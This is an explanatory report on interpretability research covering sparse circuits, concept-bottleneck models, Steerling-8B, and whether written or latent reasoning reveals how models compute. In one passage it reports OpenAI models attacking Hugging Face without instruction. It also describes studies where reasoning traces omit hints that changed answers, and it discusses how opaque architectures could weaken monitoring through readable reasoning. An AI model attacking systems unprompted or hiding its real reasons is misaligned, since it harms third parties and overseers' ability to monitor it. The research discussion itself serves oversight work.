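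The circuit correctly predicted mistakes on new kinds of input, which is the paper's best evidence that a circuit can describe the model's own computation. The evidence that dense models count in the same way is weaker, because small models might handle long lists badly for other reasons.

The full mechanism is also more complicated than these three steps. The circuit's six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the model. The team left out 59 other neurons and attention channels, with another 1,217 edges, and rescaled some activations by hand to compensate for parts it judged redundant. The team only partly explains the circuit that tracks a variable's type. In that circuit, one attention head copies the variable's name to the place where the code defines it, and a later head uses that name to find the type.

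### The cost of sparse training

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Graphics processors are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and a sparse model's scattered weights leave those blocks filled mostly with zeros. On an H100 processor, the units for block multiplication perform about 989 trillion operations a second, while the other units perform about 60 trillion. Training can't simply skip the zeros, because it has to calculate an update for every weight before selecting the largest. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues think better software would help, but sparse models will probably never be as efficient as dense ones.

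They also struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still calls this a challenge. Qwen3-32B, whose neurons Cammarata audited, has roughly a thousand times as many weights.

Human effort also limits the method. The team spent about a researcher-day on each of the three circuits it read by hand, which it had chosen because they looked simple. Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on the announcement, asked how the method would scale to a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons. According to the paper, complex behaviours would produce extremely large circuits, which people might need AI to interpret.

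In that announcement, a forum post with the same title as the paper, Leo Gao (2025) wrote that anyone is unlikely to ever train frontier models this way. The main aim is to build a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3, that researchers could study to learn how such systems work in general.

### Bridges to dense models

The team also tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones that already exist. It trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with a translator, called a bridge, before each attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder, which turns the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which does the reverse. The training loss has four parts:

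loss = prediction loss + translation error + mismatch (dense to sparse) + mismatch (sparse to dense)

For the third part, the dense model processes the text up to some layer, a bridge translates the result, and the sparse model runs the remaining layers. The mismatch is the difference between the resulting probabilities and the dense model's own. The fourth part starts with the sparse model and finishes with the dense one. If both parts are small, the two models carry interchangeable information at each layer.

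In one test, the researchers gave the dense model a string that opened with a double quotation mark. In the sparse model, they changed the number that represents the type of mark to its value for a single mark, then translated that change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar edit to a number that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

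These tests show that the translated change affects the dense model in the expected way, but not that the two models compute the answer the same way, since researchers can also steer a model with a direction found by comparing two prompts. A bridge is a form of sparse autoencoder whose features are the sparse model's activations, so any translation error leaves part of the dense model unexplained.

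### Readable but unfaithful?

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, February 2026) reported a replication on two-layer models trained on simple stories. The sparse models again had smaller circuits than a dense model on two tasks, and two of the three did on a third task. The circuits also looked readable, but four experiments suggested that they did not describe what the models were doing.

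The first used a nonsensical task, in which the correct next word after a sentence such as "when leo went to the woods" was "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The circuit for choosing the ordinary pronoun, "he" or "she", had about 10 nodes. This difference is somewhat reassuring, but the search should not have found a small circuit for a task that training would not have taught the model.

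Deleting nodes can create behaviour as well as reveal it. Suppose that for male names, one node adds 3 to the score for "is" and another subtracts 3. The two effects cancel in the complete model, but a circuit that keeps only the first node raises the score for "is" by 3.

The second experiment compared attention in the complete model and in the circuit. When the complete model chose a pronoun, one of its heads attended strongly to the name. In the circuit, the same head attended equally to every token. It still worked because the search had kept only values that were large at names and close to zero elsewhere. The circuit therefore doesn't show how the complete model finds the name.

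In the third, individual nodes changed roles. One was positive for male names in the complete model but negative for female names in the circuit, and another detected questions only in the circuit.

The last experiment tested predictions on new inputs. In sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", the pronoun refers to the first person named. Every sentence in the search paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun by matching the first person's gender or by taking the opposite of the second person's. Drori ran the search 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target loss. When both people had the same gender, the complete model was right 81% of the time, but many of the circuits were almost always wrong because they used the second rule, which the model didn't use.

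These are serious failures of the search, but they are weaker evidence against OpenAI's circuits. Drori's models had two layers, while OpenAI's usually had eight. Drori also deleted nodes by setting them to zero, which usually gave smaller circuits than setting them to their averages. Drori acknowledges that averages might have produced more faithful circuits, although the pronoun task would then have needed about 100 nodes. Drori concludes that the search is flawed, but that the results provide little evidence about sparse training itself.

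Layer normalization may also distort the results. Deleting nodes shrinks the final vector, and normalization scales it back up, which can exaggerate the effect of a few remaining nodes. When Drori kept the scaling at its original values, circuits became much larger. They predicted new cases better in one model but worse in a smaller one.

The team had already acknowledged in the original paper that its circuits were not fully faithful. A stricter test would replace each supposedly irrelevant node with values it takes on other texts, instead of with a single average. This test was much harder for the team's early circuits to pass. The team relied partly on showing that models fail without their circuits. This doesn't fully answer Drori, because a necessary node can still play a different role once other nodes are removed. The bracket circuit has better support because it correctly predicted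 the complete model's errors.

A commenter on Drori's post called the evidence that nodes change their behaviour "very crisp" but was surprised that zeros gave smaller circuits, because they had generally found the opposite. Another commenter suggested letting an adversary choose which of the discarded nodes to delete to do the most damage. In the example with two cancelling nodes, the adversary would leave the second node in place, and the false circuit would fail.

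### One weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) deleted one weight at a time from an otherwise intact model, rather than searching for circuits, and found where in ordinary text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 short rules that might describe those places, such as "the current word is 'import' or 'from'".

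A good rule has to pass two tests. The model should work almost normally when the weight is deleted everywhere except where the rule applies, and deleting the weight only where the rule applies should cause most of the damage that deleting it everywhere does. Suppose deleting a weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010. If keeping it only where the rule applies reduces that increase to 0.0001, the rule accounts for 90% of the effect. If keeping it only where the rule does not apply leaves an increase of 0.0009, 10% of the effect lies outside the rule. The researchers required at least 75% for the first figure and at most 25% for the second, and they rejected any rule that applied to more than half of the text.

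The table shows the share of nonzero weights that passed on new text, first on one sample and then reliably across ten.

| Model | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models are the fairest comparison because both were trained on the same stories. The sparse model had about six times as many weights that passed reliably. This result supports sparse training and doesn't depend on the method Drori criticised.

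Most nonzero weights still failed, even in OpenAI's model. This may be partly because the rules could test only nearby tokens and could not express ideas such as "inside an open string". The researchers add that the great majority of weights in these models have explanations, but they include the zero weights, which need no explanation.

A rule also describes when a weight matters but not what it computes. Rules for individual weights can still add useful detail. One neuron in OpenAI's model appeared to detect numbers in general, but its nine input weights had separate rules, including rules for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

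### Sparse circuits without sparse weights

Some later work tries to get small circuits with less compute. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) limits the number of active neurons instead of the number of weights. Each MLP layer in its five-layer model has 8,192 neurons, and only the 8 strongest stay active for each token. Given a description of a neuron, a language model was right 87% of the time when predicting whether the neuron was active, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss.

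Half of the circuits that Korznikov and colleagues extracted needed 12 neurons or fewer to reproduce a prediction. But each active neuron is still densely connected to the residual stream, and each circuit covers only one prompt. They also set the neurons outside the circuit to zero, so their circuits need the same checks as Drori's.

Changing how models are trained may be unnecessary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that dense models already have small circuits made of neurons. It tests these circuits with mean ablation. The commenter who proposed an adversary suspected that recent work on neurons might have the same weakness, but had not checked.

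Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start from a finished dense model. They approximate each weight matrix W as a product of two matrices with many zeros:

W ≈ A × B

Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads some numbers and writes others. The researchers replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 Small this way and then fine-tuned the remaining weights. The resulting model had a loss of 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model trained with sparse weights from the start, and used less than 1% as much text.

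They also extracted circuits from the model with sparse training. On two of four tasks, deleting the circuit hardly harmed the model or even helped it, so the circuit was not necessary. This is a limited test of OpenAI's method, because about 32% of the model's weights were nonzero, compared with 0.1% in OpenAI's, and the researchers chose the circuits' nodes differently.

Yan and colleagues tested their method on models as large as Qwen3.5-27B, but in that model they replaced only one matrix, so the rest is as hard to trace as before.

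## Can a language model be built to work through named concepts?

Sparse training still leaves people to work out what each neuron means. In a concept bottleneck model, the designers choose a list of concepts before training. Training then ties one unit of the model to each concept, and every prediction has to pass through those units.

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built two such models. One graded the severity of knee arthritis from X-rays, using 10 concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The other identified 200 species of bird from 112 attributes, such as wing colour. Each model has two parts:

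c = g(x)

y = f(c)

Here g turns the image x into a value for each concept, and f turns those values into a prediction. The training images must be labeled with both the concepts and the answers, but new images need no labels.

As an invented example, suppose that f computes severity as 0.6 × bone spurs + 0.4 × narrowing, with both graded from 0 to 3. An X-ray graded 2 for bone spurs and 1 for narrowing has a severity of 1.6. A radiologist who recognises that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image can change the 2 to 0, which lowers the severity to 0.4. This edit is also a counterfactual explanation of the original prediction.

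Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by substituting the recorded concept labels. Correcting two of the ten X-ray concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. The bird model also improved, but a large gain required correcting several groups of attributes. The bird results are optimistic because the simulation assumed that experts make no mistakes and that all birds of one species look alike.

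The accuracy of the models before any correction depended on how the researchers trained the two parts:

| Training | X-ray error (grades) | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Both parts together | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| g first, then f on g's outputs | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Separately, with f on the true concept labels | 0.435 | 24.0% |

Training the parts separately made corrections most effective, because f had learned from the same kind of values that a person supplies. Training them together usually gave better predictions but could degrade the concepts. When the researchers gave the concept labels too little weight in the X-ray model, correcting its concepts slightly increased its errors.

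The bottleneck also identified concepts more accurately than simple classifiers applied to an ordinary network's activations after training. The classifiers got the bird attributes wrong 9% of the time, compared with 3% for the bottleneck.

### Missing concepts and leaked information

A bottleneck can pass on only the concepts on its list, so an animal classifier will struggle to recognise reptiles if nobody listed "scales". *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) expresses the requirement for a sufficient list as I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0, which means that once the concepts C are known, the input X should add almost no information about the answer Y. Real lists seldom meet this standard, because labels are expensive and designers can't foresee every concept a task will need.

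If the list of concepts is incomplete, a model can learn to encode extra information in the concept values, which researchers call leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes an experiment in which a model had to tell odd digits from even ones using only two concepts. If the concepts are "is a 3" and "is a 4", neither applies to a 7 or an 8. But if the units output probabilities, 7s might typically get 0.04 and 0.01, while 8s get 0.02 and 0.03. The last layer can learn to tell these pairs apart, so the model correctly labels 7s odd and 8s even using information that has nothing to do with 3s and 4s.

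Rounding every concept to 0 or 1 removes these small differences. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that the strictest version, which also trains the two parts separately, lowers accuracy because the parts can't adapt to each other.

A direct test for leakage is to shuffle the concept labels among the training images and retrain the model. The labels then contain no information about the image or the answer, so a model that relies on its concepts should do no better than guessing. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) applied this test to image classifiers. The paper's own design showed no sign of leakage, but there was strong leakage in a label-free bottleneck, which gets its concept labels from other AI models instead of people.

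Espinosa Zarlenga argues that designers should not try to eliminate leakage. If the list of concepts is incomplete, a model without leakage will be inaccurate, and its concepts still won't fully explain the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga instead proposes training the model to predict well when a person has set every concept correctly, so that leakage doesn't interfere with corrections. This helps people who correct the model more than people who read its explanations. If the bone-spur unit also carries information about which hospital took the X-ray, readers will credit bone spurs with an effect that partly comes from the hospital.

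Later designs added a side channel, which gives the extra information a place of its own:

y = f(c, z)

Here z, the side channel, is a set of unlabeled numbers. It restores accuracy, but Koh and colleagues had already pointed out that it may also contain information about the listed concepts. If it does, setting bone spurs to zero removes only part of their effect, just as deleting sex from the heart-attack model left much of its influence in other inputs. Gao and colleagues describe a 2025 language model, CB-LLM, that uses adversarial training to remove information about the concepts from z.

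### A library of 33,000 concepts

In August 2026, the company Guide Labs presented Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters and a concept layer. A model that writes about everything needs far more concepts than a bird classifier, and people could not label a trillion words by hand. Madsen and colleagues therefore built an automated system called Atlas:

1. A language model tagged 44 million short passages, producing about 14 million different tags, such as "missing dog" and "missing pet incident".
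2. An algorithm sorted similar tags into 80,000 groups. Language models rejected about 17,000 incoherent groups, named the others and merged near-duplicates, which left 33,732 concepts.
3. A smaller model learned to assign these concepts to text and labelled a corpus of 1.5 trillion tokens.

The labels became less accurate at each step. A language model rated their relevance on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average fell from 3.62 for the original tags to 3.50 for the concepts derived from them, then to 2.94 for the smaller model's labels, which Steerling-8B learned from.

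Each label also applies to a whole passage, without indicating which words express the concept. Training handles this by calculating the probability that the concept appears at least once:

p(passage) = 1 − product over tokens of (1 − p(token))

If three tokens have probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the passage gets 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2, or about 0.84, so one clear mention of a concept is enough to give the passage a high probability.

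### From concepts to the next word

The concept layer sits between the transformer's last block and the step that scores possible tokens. It splits the final vector h into three parts:

h = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

Every concept has its own learned vector, which the layer multiplies by the concept's activation. The model learns about 100,000 unnamed concepts without labels, and these work like a side channel. The remainder is whatever the concepts do not reproduce.

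The scoring step is linear, so each token's score is also a sum of contributions. The table uses invented numbers to show how the score for the word "goal" might add up.

| Part | Activation | Effect at full activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football (named) | 0.9 | 4 | 3.6 |
| Business news (named) | 0.2 | −1 | −0.2 |
| Unnamed concept | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Remainder | | | 0.6 |
| Score for "goal" | | | 5.5 |

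This resembles the lender's formula, with concepts in place of income and debt. The finished model uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts per token, so a person could read the whole list. However, a network with billions of parameters computes the activations, and the sum doesn't explain how it does so.

The exact sum of the contributions is also less of an achievement than it seems, because the remainder is defined as whatever is left over. The contributions would add up for any set of concepts, even random ones. In *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures*, Barbiero (2026) draws the architecture as a diagram and concludes that Steerling is a "residual model". Barbiero works at IBM Research but is not a fully independent critic, since Madsen and colleagues thank him for comments on their paper.

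Madsen and colleagues recognise that a large remainder would make the sum exact but useless. They randomly drop the remainder during training so the model can't depend on it, and train the unnamed concepts to reproduce what the named ones miss. They also penalise linear overlap between the named and unnamed parts. They kept the remainder because removing it in a smaller test reduced the model's abilities too much.

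To limit leakage, training initially replaces the model's concept predictions with the Atlas labels, which contain no hidden extra information. It does this less often over time, until the model uses only its own predictions, as it must after training. Leakage could therefore develop in the later stages. The overlap penalty wouldn't prevent this, because it compares the named part with the unnamed part and doesn't measure whether a "sports" concept also contains information about gender. The shuffled-label test would be more informative, but it requires training another model.

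### Making a missing word familiar

Steerling-8B can also attribute its output to words in the prompt. A mask token can stand in for a missing word because the model learned by filling in hidden tokens. This training method, masked diffusion, divides the text into blocks of 64 tokens and hides a random share of each, whereas an ordinary language model always sees every earlier word. Guide Labs kept hiding words in prompts when it trained the model to follow instructions.

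The influence of word i is then:

influence = score with the word visible − score with the word hidden

If hiding "striker" lowered the score for "goal" from 5.5 to 2.5, "striker" would get 3 points. This measures the effect of hiding the word, which differs slightly from the effect of deleting it, because the mask still shows that some word belongs there.

In practice, the designers use Integrated Gradients, with the mask token as the baseline. The model trains on both ends of the path from the mask to the word, but never on the points between them, which are blends of the two vectors. Madsen and colleagues describe the path as made of states the model trained on, which is true only of its ends.

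### Five conditions for a built-in explanation

Madsen and colleagues define a model as inherently interpretable if its explanations meet five conditions:

| Condition | What it requires | Example of what it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The explanation refers to quantities the model uses to compute its output | A separate model fitted afterwards, as in LIME |
| Agreement | The explanation predicts what happens when someone changes those quantities | A concept that a classifier can detect in the activations but that has no effect on the output |
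| Validity | Training prepared the model for changes of that kind | Random words as stand-ins for missing ones |
| Interpretation | The label accurately describes the quantity | A "sports" concept that also carries information about gender |
| Coverage | The explained parts account for enough of the output, and the rest is reported | A sum in which the remainder does most of the work |

Agreement has a precise form:

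|observed change − predicted change| ≤ ξ

The designer chooses the tolerance ξ and how much coverage is enough. In the invented example, setting football to zero will lower the score for "goal" by exactly 3.6 if nothing else changes. But if someone weakens football in an earlier layer or edits the prompt, other concepts will change too, and the prediction may fail. Madsen and colleagues accept that their definition covers only specified questions about a model and does not make every neuron or attention head understandable.

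The architecture guarantees nativeness, and it guarantees agreement for changes in the last step. Interpretation and coverage are matters of degree and must be measured.

### How much do the named concepts explain?

Guide Labs measures coverage by comparing the sizes of the three parts:

coverage = (|named| + |unnamed|) / (|named| + |unnamed| + |remainder|)

The average was 87.6% for the base model and 89.3% after instruction training. The invented example comes to (3.4 + 1.5) / 5.5, or 89%.

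This figure includes the unnamed concepts, so it does not show how much the named ones contribute to a prediction. If the named concepts had contributed 0.4 and the unnamed ones 4.5, coverage would still have been 89%. The share from the named concepts alone would be a better measure for a reader. It is 62% in the first case and 7% in the second. The unnamed concepts also need labels after training, just like the features of a sparse autoencoder.

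Guide Labs tested the concept names on people. For each of 100 concepts, annotators saw words that appear unusually often in passages with that label. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses, were borderline in 27%, and were incoherent in 17%. In a second round, eight annotators rated how well different names fitted the words for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where the names came from:

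| Name | Average fit (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Atlas's name | 3.98 |
| Name written by another annotator | 3.50 |
| Name of a different concept with a similar label | 2.72 |
| Name of a nearby concept in the subject classification | 2.08 |

The names are therefore about as good as those people would write, at least for this small sample. But the study tested whether names fit the labelled text, and a name can fit the text yet poorly describe what the model's unit does. Another measure comes closer to testing this by checking which tokens each concept makes more likely. A language model rated how well those tokens matched the concept's name, with an average score of 3.77 out of 5 for the base model.

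A stronger test is to change a concept and observe the text. The designers promote a concept by adding its vector to the model's activations across several layers. They suppress one by pushing the activations in the opposite direction and subtracting the concept's contribution from the scores of tokens it favours. They change only those tokens' scores because subtracting the contribution from every token's score can promote irrelevant words. For example, doing so to suppress a concept for publishing would have promoted "breakpoints".

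At first, the model responded poorly to such changes. About a third of the less common concepts did not activate at any strength, and the text became less fluent. Guide Labs then trained the model on these changes, and its score rose from 1.02 to 1.15 on a scale from 0 to 2 that combines fluency with the presence of the concept. Describing the concept in the prompt had scored 1.16 on the earlier version, so the concept layer offered no clear advantage over prompting.

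### What the concept layer costs

To find out whether a concept layer becomes more costly as models grow, Madsen and colleagues trained small models with and without one, over a thousandfold range of computing power. They did this both for masked diffusion and for ordinary next-token prediction, and fitted a curve to the best loss at each level of compute C:

loss = a × C^α

| Type of model | α without concepts | α with concepts |
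|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | −0.060 | −0.070 |
| Masked diffusion | −0.053 | −0.072 |

A more negative α means the loss falls faster. The paper calls the difference a small, fixed offset and concludes that the penalty does not grow with scale. Measures of concept quality also improved with compute.

The concept library is the same size in every model, so the concept layer makes up about 89% of the parameters in a model with 10 million and 4% in one with eight billion. This puts the smallest concept models at a disadvantage that shrinks with scale, so the faster fall doesn't show that concepts help a model learn. The 4% also doesn't measure how much ability the model loses.

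A concept layer's long-run effect on loss remains uncertain. The researchers also estimated the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. For next-token models, it was 1.86 without concepts and 1.19 with them. It is hard to believe that a concept layer would eventually make text that much more predictable. The 90% interval for the second estimate runs from 0.49 to 1.59, so experiments at this scale can't determine the limit. A related fit, however, predicted the loss of Steerling-8B fairly well, at 2.61 compared with an actual 2.72.

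Guide Labs benchmarked the model against open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The two columns below are averages over different sets of tests.

| Model | Base version | Instruction-trained version |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not compared |
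| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The base version of Steerling-8B scored about 11% below the average of its peers, which matches the paper's claim of roughly 10%. The gap was about 26% for the instruction-trained version, which most people would use. None of the peers is recent, so the gap to the best models of late 2026 is much larger.

These comparisons can't isolate the concept layer's effect on performance, because Steerling-8B also had less training, different data and a less common training method, masked diffusion. The base version of LLaDA, which also uses masked diffusion, scored ten points higher, so the method alone doesn't explain the gap. Guide Labs also found that it had hidden too many tokens late in training, which damaged the model's general knowledge. Further training raised the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from about 30% to 46%.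 Comparing Steerling-8B with an otherwise identical model without concepts would show the layer's effect much more clearly. Outside tests would be especially valuable because Guide Labs produced all of these figures itself and offers the model through its own product.

### Backpacks and separate streams

Backpack language models, introduced in 2023, build meaning in at the level of words. Each word in the vocabulary has several fixed vectors, called sense vectors, and the model adds them up with weights that depend on the context:

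output = sum over senses of (weight × sense vector)

Suppose "bank" has one sense vector that promotes "money" and another that promotes "river". In a sentence about a boat, the model might give them weights of 0.1 and 0.8. The weights are never negative, so a vector that promotes "river" in one sentence can't suppress it in another. An edit to a sense vector also applies wherever the model uses that sense.

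Nobody has to write a list of concepts in advance, but people still have to work out what each sense vector means. The sum also doesn't show how the network computes the weights. Gao and colleagues add that a sum of fixed senses may be too simple when words change each other's meaning. For example, the meaning of "hot dog" is hard to get by adding a sense of "hot" to a sense of "dog".

CoCoMix, from 2025, takes its concepts from a sparse autoencoder. During training, the model learns to predict these concepts alongside the next token and mixes them into its later processing. This avoids the work of building a library like Atlas, but the autoencoder limits how good the concepts can be.

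*The Dual-Stream Transformer* (Kerce and Fox, 2026) separates a model's operations by splitting the residual stream in two, but it doesn't name any concepts. Attention layers write only to one stream, which starts with the tokens' own vectors, and MLP layers write only to the other, which starts at zero. Both kinds of layer still read the sum of the two streams, so the design separates their outputs but not their inputs.

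The architecture also limits how attention heads exchange information. In the strictest form, each head's content stays in its own part of the stream, and the MLP layers also keep those parts separate. An intermediate form lets heads mix only by multiplying each head's output by a single number, so a table of 36 numbers describes the exchange among six heads.

| Mixing between heads | Loss | Increase |
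|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 2.42 | |
| One number per pair of heads | 2.48 | 2.5% |
| None in attention | 2.50 | 3.3% |
| None in attention or MLP layers | 2.62 | 7.9% |

The strictest form therefore raises the loss by about 8% compared with the unrestricted model. The unrestricted model in this table already has two streams, so that figure excludes the effect of splitting the stream, which raised the loss by about 3% in a separate test.

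An 8% increase in loss looks larger when converted into computing power, as Bushnaq did for sparse autoencoders. If loss fell with compute as it did in Guide Labs' ordinary next-token models, offsetting that increase would take about 3.5 times as much computing power. The conversion is rough because the two groups used very different data.

The restrictions made attention heads more specialised. When heads couldn't mix, one of them attended most strongly to the right noun for a pronoun or description in 48% of cases, compared with 25–30% for heads in the unrestricted model. A person could more easily decide which head to study, but would still have to discover what it does.

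Kerce and Fox trained these 29-million-parameter models on grade-school teaching materials. They caution that such orderly text probably makes readable structure easier to learn, and that the trade-off could worsen in larger models trained on web text.

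## Does written reasoning explain a model, and which architectures remove it?

Many leading language models work through a hard problem in text before answering. This text, called a chain of thought, lets people read an intermediate stage of the model's work, as Steerling-8B's concepts do, but it doesn't require a predefined list of concepts or a special layer in the model.

### Why long problems get written down

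Each layer of a transformer can use only what lower layers have produced, for the current token and for earlier ones. A model with 48 layers can therefore run at most 48 layers in sequence before it produces a token. A longer prompt gives the model more to process in parallel but doesn't raise this limit.

The new token then enters at the first layer, and all 48 layers can build on it. If each step of a calculation takes four layers, the model can do 12 steps without writing anything, so a calculation with 30 consecutive steps has to pass through text at least twice. A result that took all 48 layers to compute can reach later steps only through the tokens the model writes.

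*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure called opaque serial depth, roughly the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through anything readable. In an ordinary transformer this depth is fairly small, which is the main reason to expect long reasoning to appear in the text.

The argument doesn't cover problems a model can solve in a single pass, and 12 steps may be enough for many everyday questions. It also doesn't guarantee that the text is complete or in plain English.

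### Causing the answer and revealing the reasons

Written reasoning can cause an answer without revealing what mattered most. Suppose the lender gives a language model an application along with a loan officer's remark that the applicant seems unreliable. The model writes that the debt is high for the income and refuses the loan. The sentence about debt may well have led to the refusal, but the remark may be why the model wrote about debt. Written reasoning can also be accurate without causing the answer, if a model settles on an answer immediately and then writes down its actual reasons.

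Researchers test whether written reasoning causes the answer by changing the reasoning. In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) replaced the written reasoning for one problem with the reasoning for another, and the answer changed 95% of the time. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) cut the reasoning short and checked when the answer stopped changing. Their models needed 47% to 98% of the written reasoning to settle on an answer, so the text mattered, although some of it came afterward. These models were small, with about a billion parameters or fewer, and the researchers had trained them on arithmetic and logic problems. A larger model might be able to solve the same problems without writing anything.

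To test whether a model's written reasoning reveals the reasons for its answer, researchers usually add a hint to the question and select cases in which the hint changed the answer. They then check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now old, but the test is still standard.

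Incomplete reasoning can still be valuable. In July 2026, several of OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, said that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could work out what had happened (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*). OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, in controlled tests, one model judges another's behaviour substantially better when it can read the other's reasoning than when it sees only actions and final answers.

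### Three ways to take reasoning out of words

Turning a vector of thousands of numbers into a single token discards most of the information in it, and writing hundreds of tokens is slow. Designers have tried several architectures that avoid one or both of these problems.

**Continuous thoughts.** Models such as Coconut and CODI feed their final vector back in as the next input instead of turning it into a token. Coconut starts as a model that reasons in text, and training replaces the written steps with vectors, one after another. CODI learns to reason in text and in vectors at the same time, and training pushes its internal state just before the answer to match in both cases. On one set of logic problems, Dilgren and Wiegreffe's version of GPT-2 Small produced about 93 tokens per problem with written reasoning, compared with 9 for Coconut.

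**Looped transformers.** These models pass each token through the same layers several times before producing an output:

effective depth = fixed layers + number of loops × looped layers

Looping a model's layers adds depth without adding parameters. In *OpenAI Astra looped transformers*, Raschka gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice and so acts like a model with 44. Kahn reports that looped models have matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. According to the forum post *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, the research model Huginn can run 64 loops, while Loopie, the largest openly described looped model, uses two.

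**Text diffusion.** Steerling-8B fills in hidden tokens. Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma instead starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block on each pass, so it can change the first word after drafting the last.

The table compares these designs for an invented model with 48 layers.

| Architecture | From one readable point to the next | Layers in between |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | text → 48 layers → token | 48 |
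| Looped, 4 loops | text → 48 layers, four times → token | 192 |
| Continuous thoughts, 6 vectors | text → 48 layers → vector → 48 layers → … → sixth vector → 48 layers → token | 336 |
| Text diffusion, 16 passes | text → 48 layers → draft → 48 layers → … → finished block | 768 |

These figures assume that nobody can read the intermediate vectors or drafts. If people could read every draft the diffusion model produces, its figure would fall from 768 to 48.

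### Can people decode continuous thoughts?

Dilgren and Wiegreffe first checked whether Coconut and CODI needed their latent reasoning vectors. They stopped the reasoning after zero to five of the usual six vectors. On two sets of logic problems, the models almost always gave the same answer with no vectors as with all six.

This result undermines an earlier explanation of Coconut's success, that its vectors explore many paths through a problem at once. GPT-2 Small solved 98% of one set of logic problems with Coconut, 74% with written reasoning and 76% with no reasoning, but the three versions had been trained differently. When the researchers trained each model to answer in all three ways, the models did exactly as well on the logic problems with Coconut's vectors as with no reasoning.

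The models did use their vectors on arithmetic problems, so the researchers tried to read the vectors from those problems. One problem asked how long someone spent on 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudoku puzzles at 5 minutes each. Using the logit lens, which converts a vector into likely tokens, they found 30, 40 and 70 in successive vectors. These are the results of the steps a person would write: 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70.

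For problems the models got right, the researchers found a complete correct solution in the vectors up to 65–93% of the time. This search could succeed by chance, because it accepted any of the ten likeliest tokens for each vector and the researchers already knew which numbers to look for. They therefore developed a second method that doesn't need a known solution. It derives possible steps from the decoded tokens, alters the problem and checks whether the tokens change accordingly. For example, if each sudoku took 6 minutes instead of 5, the 40 should become 48. The method found a verified solution for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones, which is a serious limitation because people often want an explanation when an answer is wrong.

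Chang and colleagues are more optimistic and call the vectors faithful encodings of reasoning steps. They found that a simple linear formula could convert the vectors into something close to the model's internal state after the matching written step. Their interventions are less convincing:

| Intervention | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Remove every latent vector | 10.7% |
| Keep only the first | 8.7% |
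| Move an early vector towards the right answer | 21.5–24.1% |
| Swap in the vectors from another problem | 2.5% |
| Swap in the written reasoning from another problem | 95.0% |

The model reached the same answer about nine times out of ten without any vectors, so most of its answers didn't depend on them. Moving a vector towards the right answer shows that vectors can influence the output, but the researchers chose those changes for their effect on the answer. The paper points out that swapped vectors pushed the model towards the other problem's answer more often than swapped text did, but swapping vectors changed only 2.5% of answers.

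Decoding therefore worked best on short arithmetic, where each step produces a number with its own token. It is less clear what to decode from an argument about, say, whether a contract is fair.

### Training latent steps to stay readable

A designer who controls training can make latent steps easier to read from the start. Fan, Svete and Lee (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, present LOTUS, a looped model with a set of blank positions between the question and the answer. It processes all of them together over several loops. Training then minimises:

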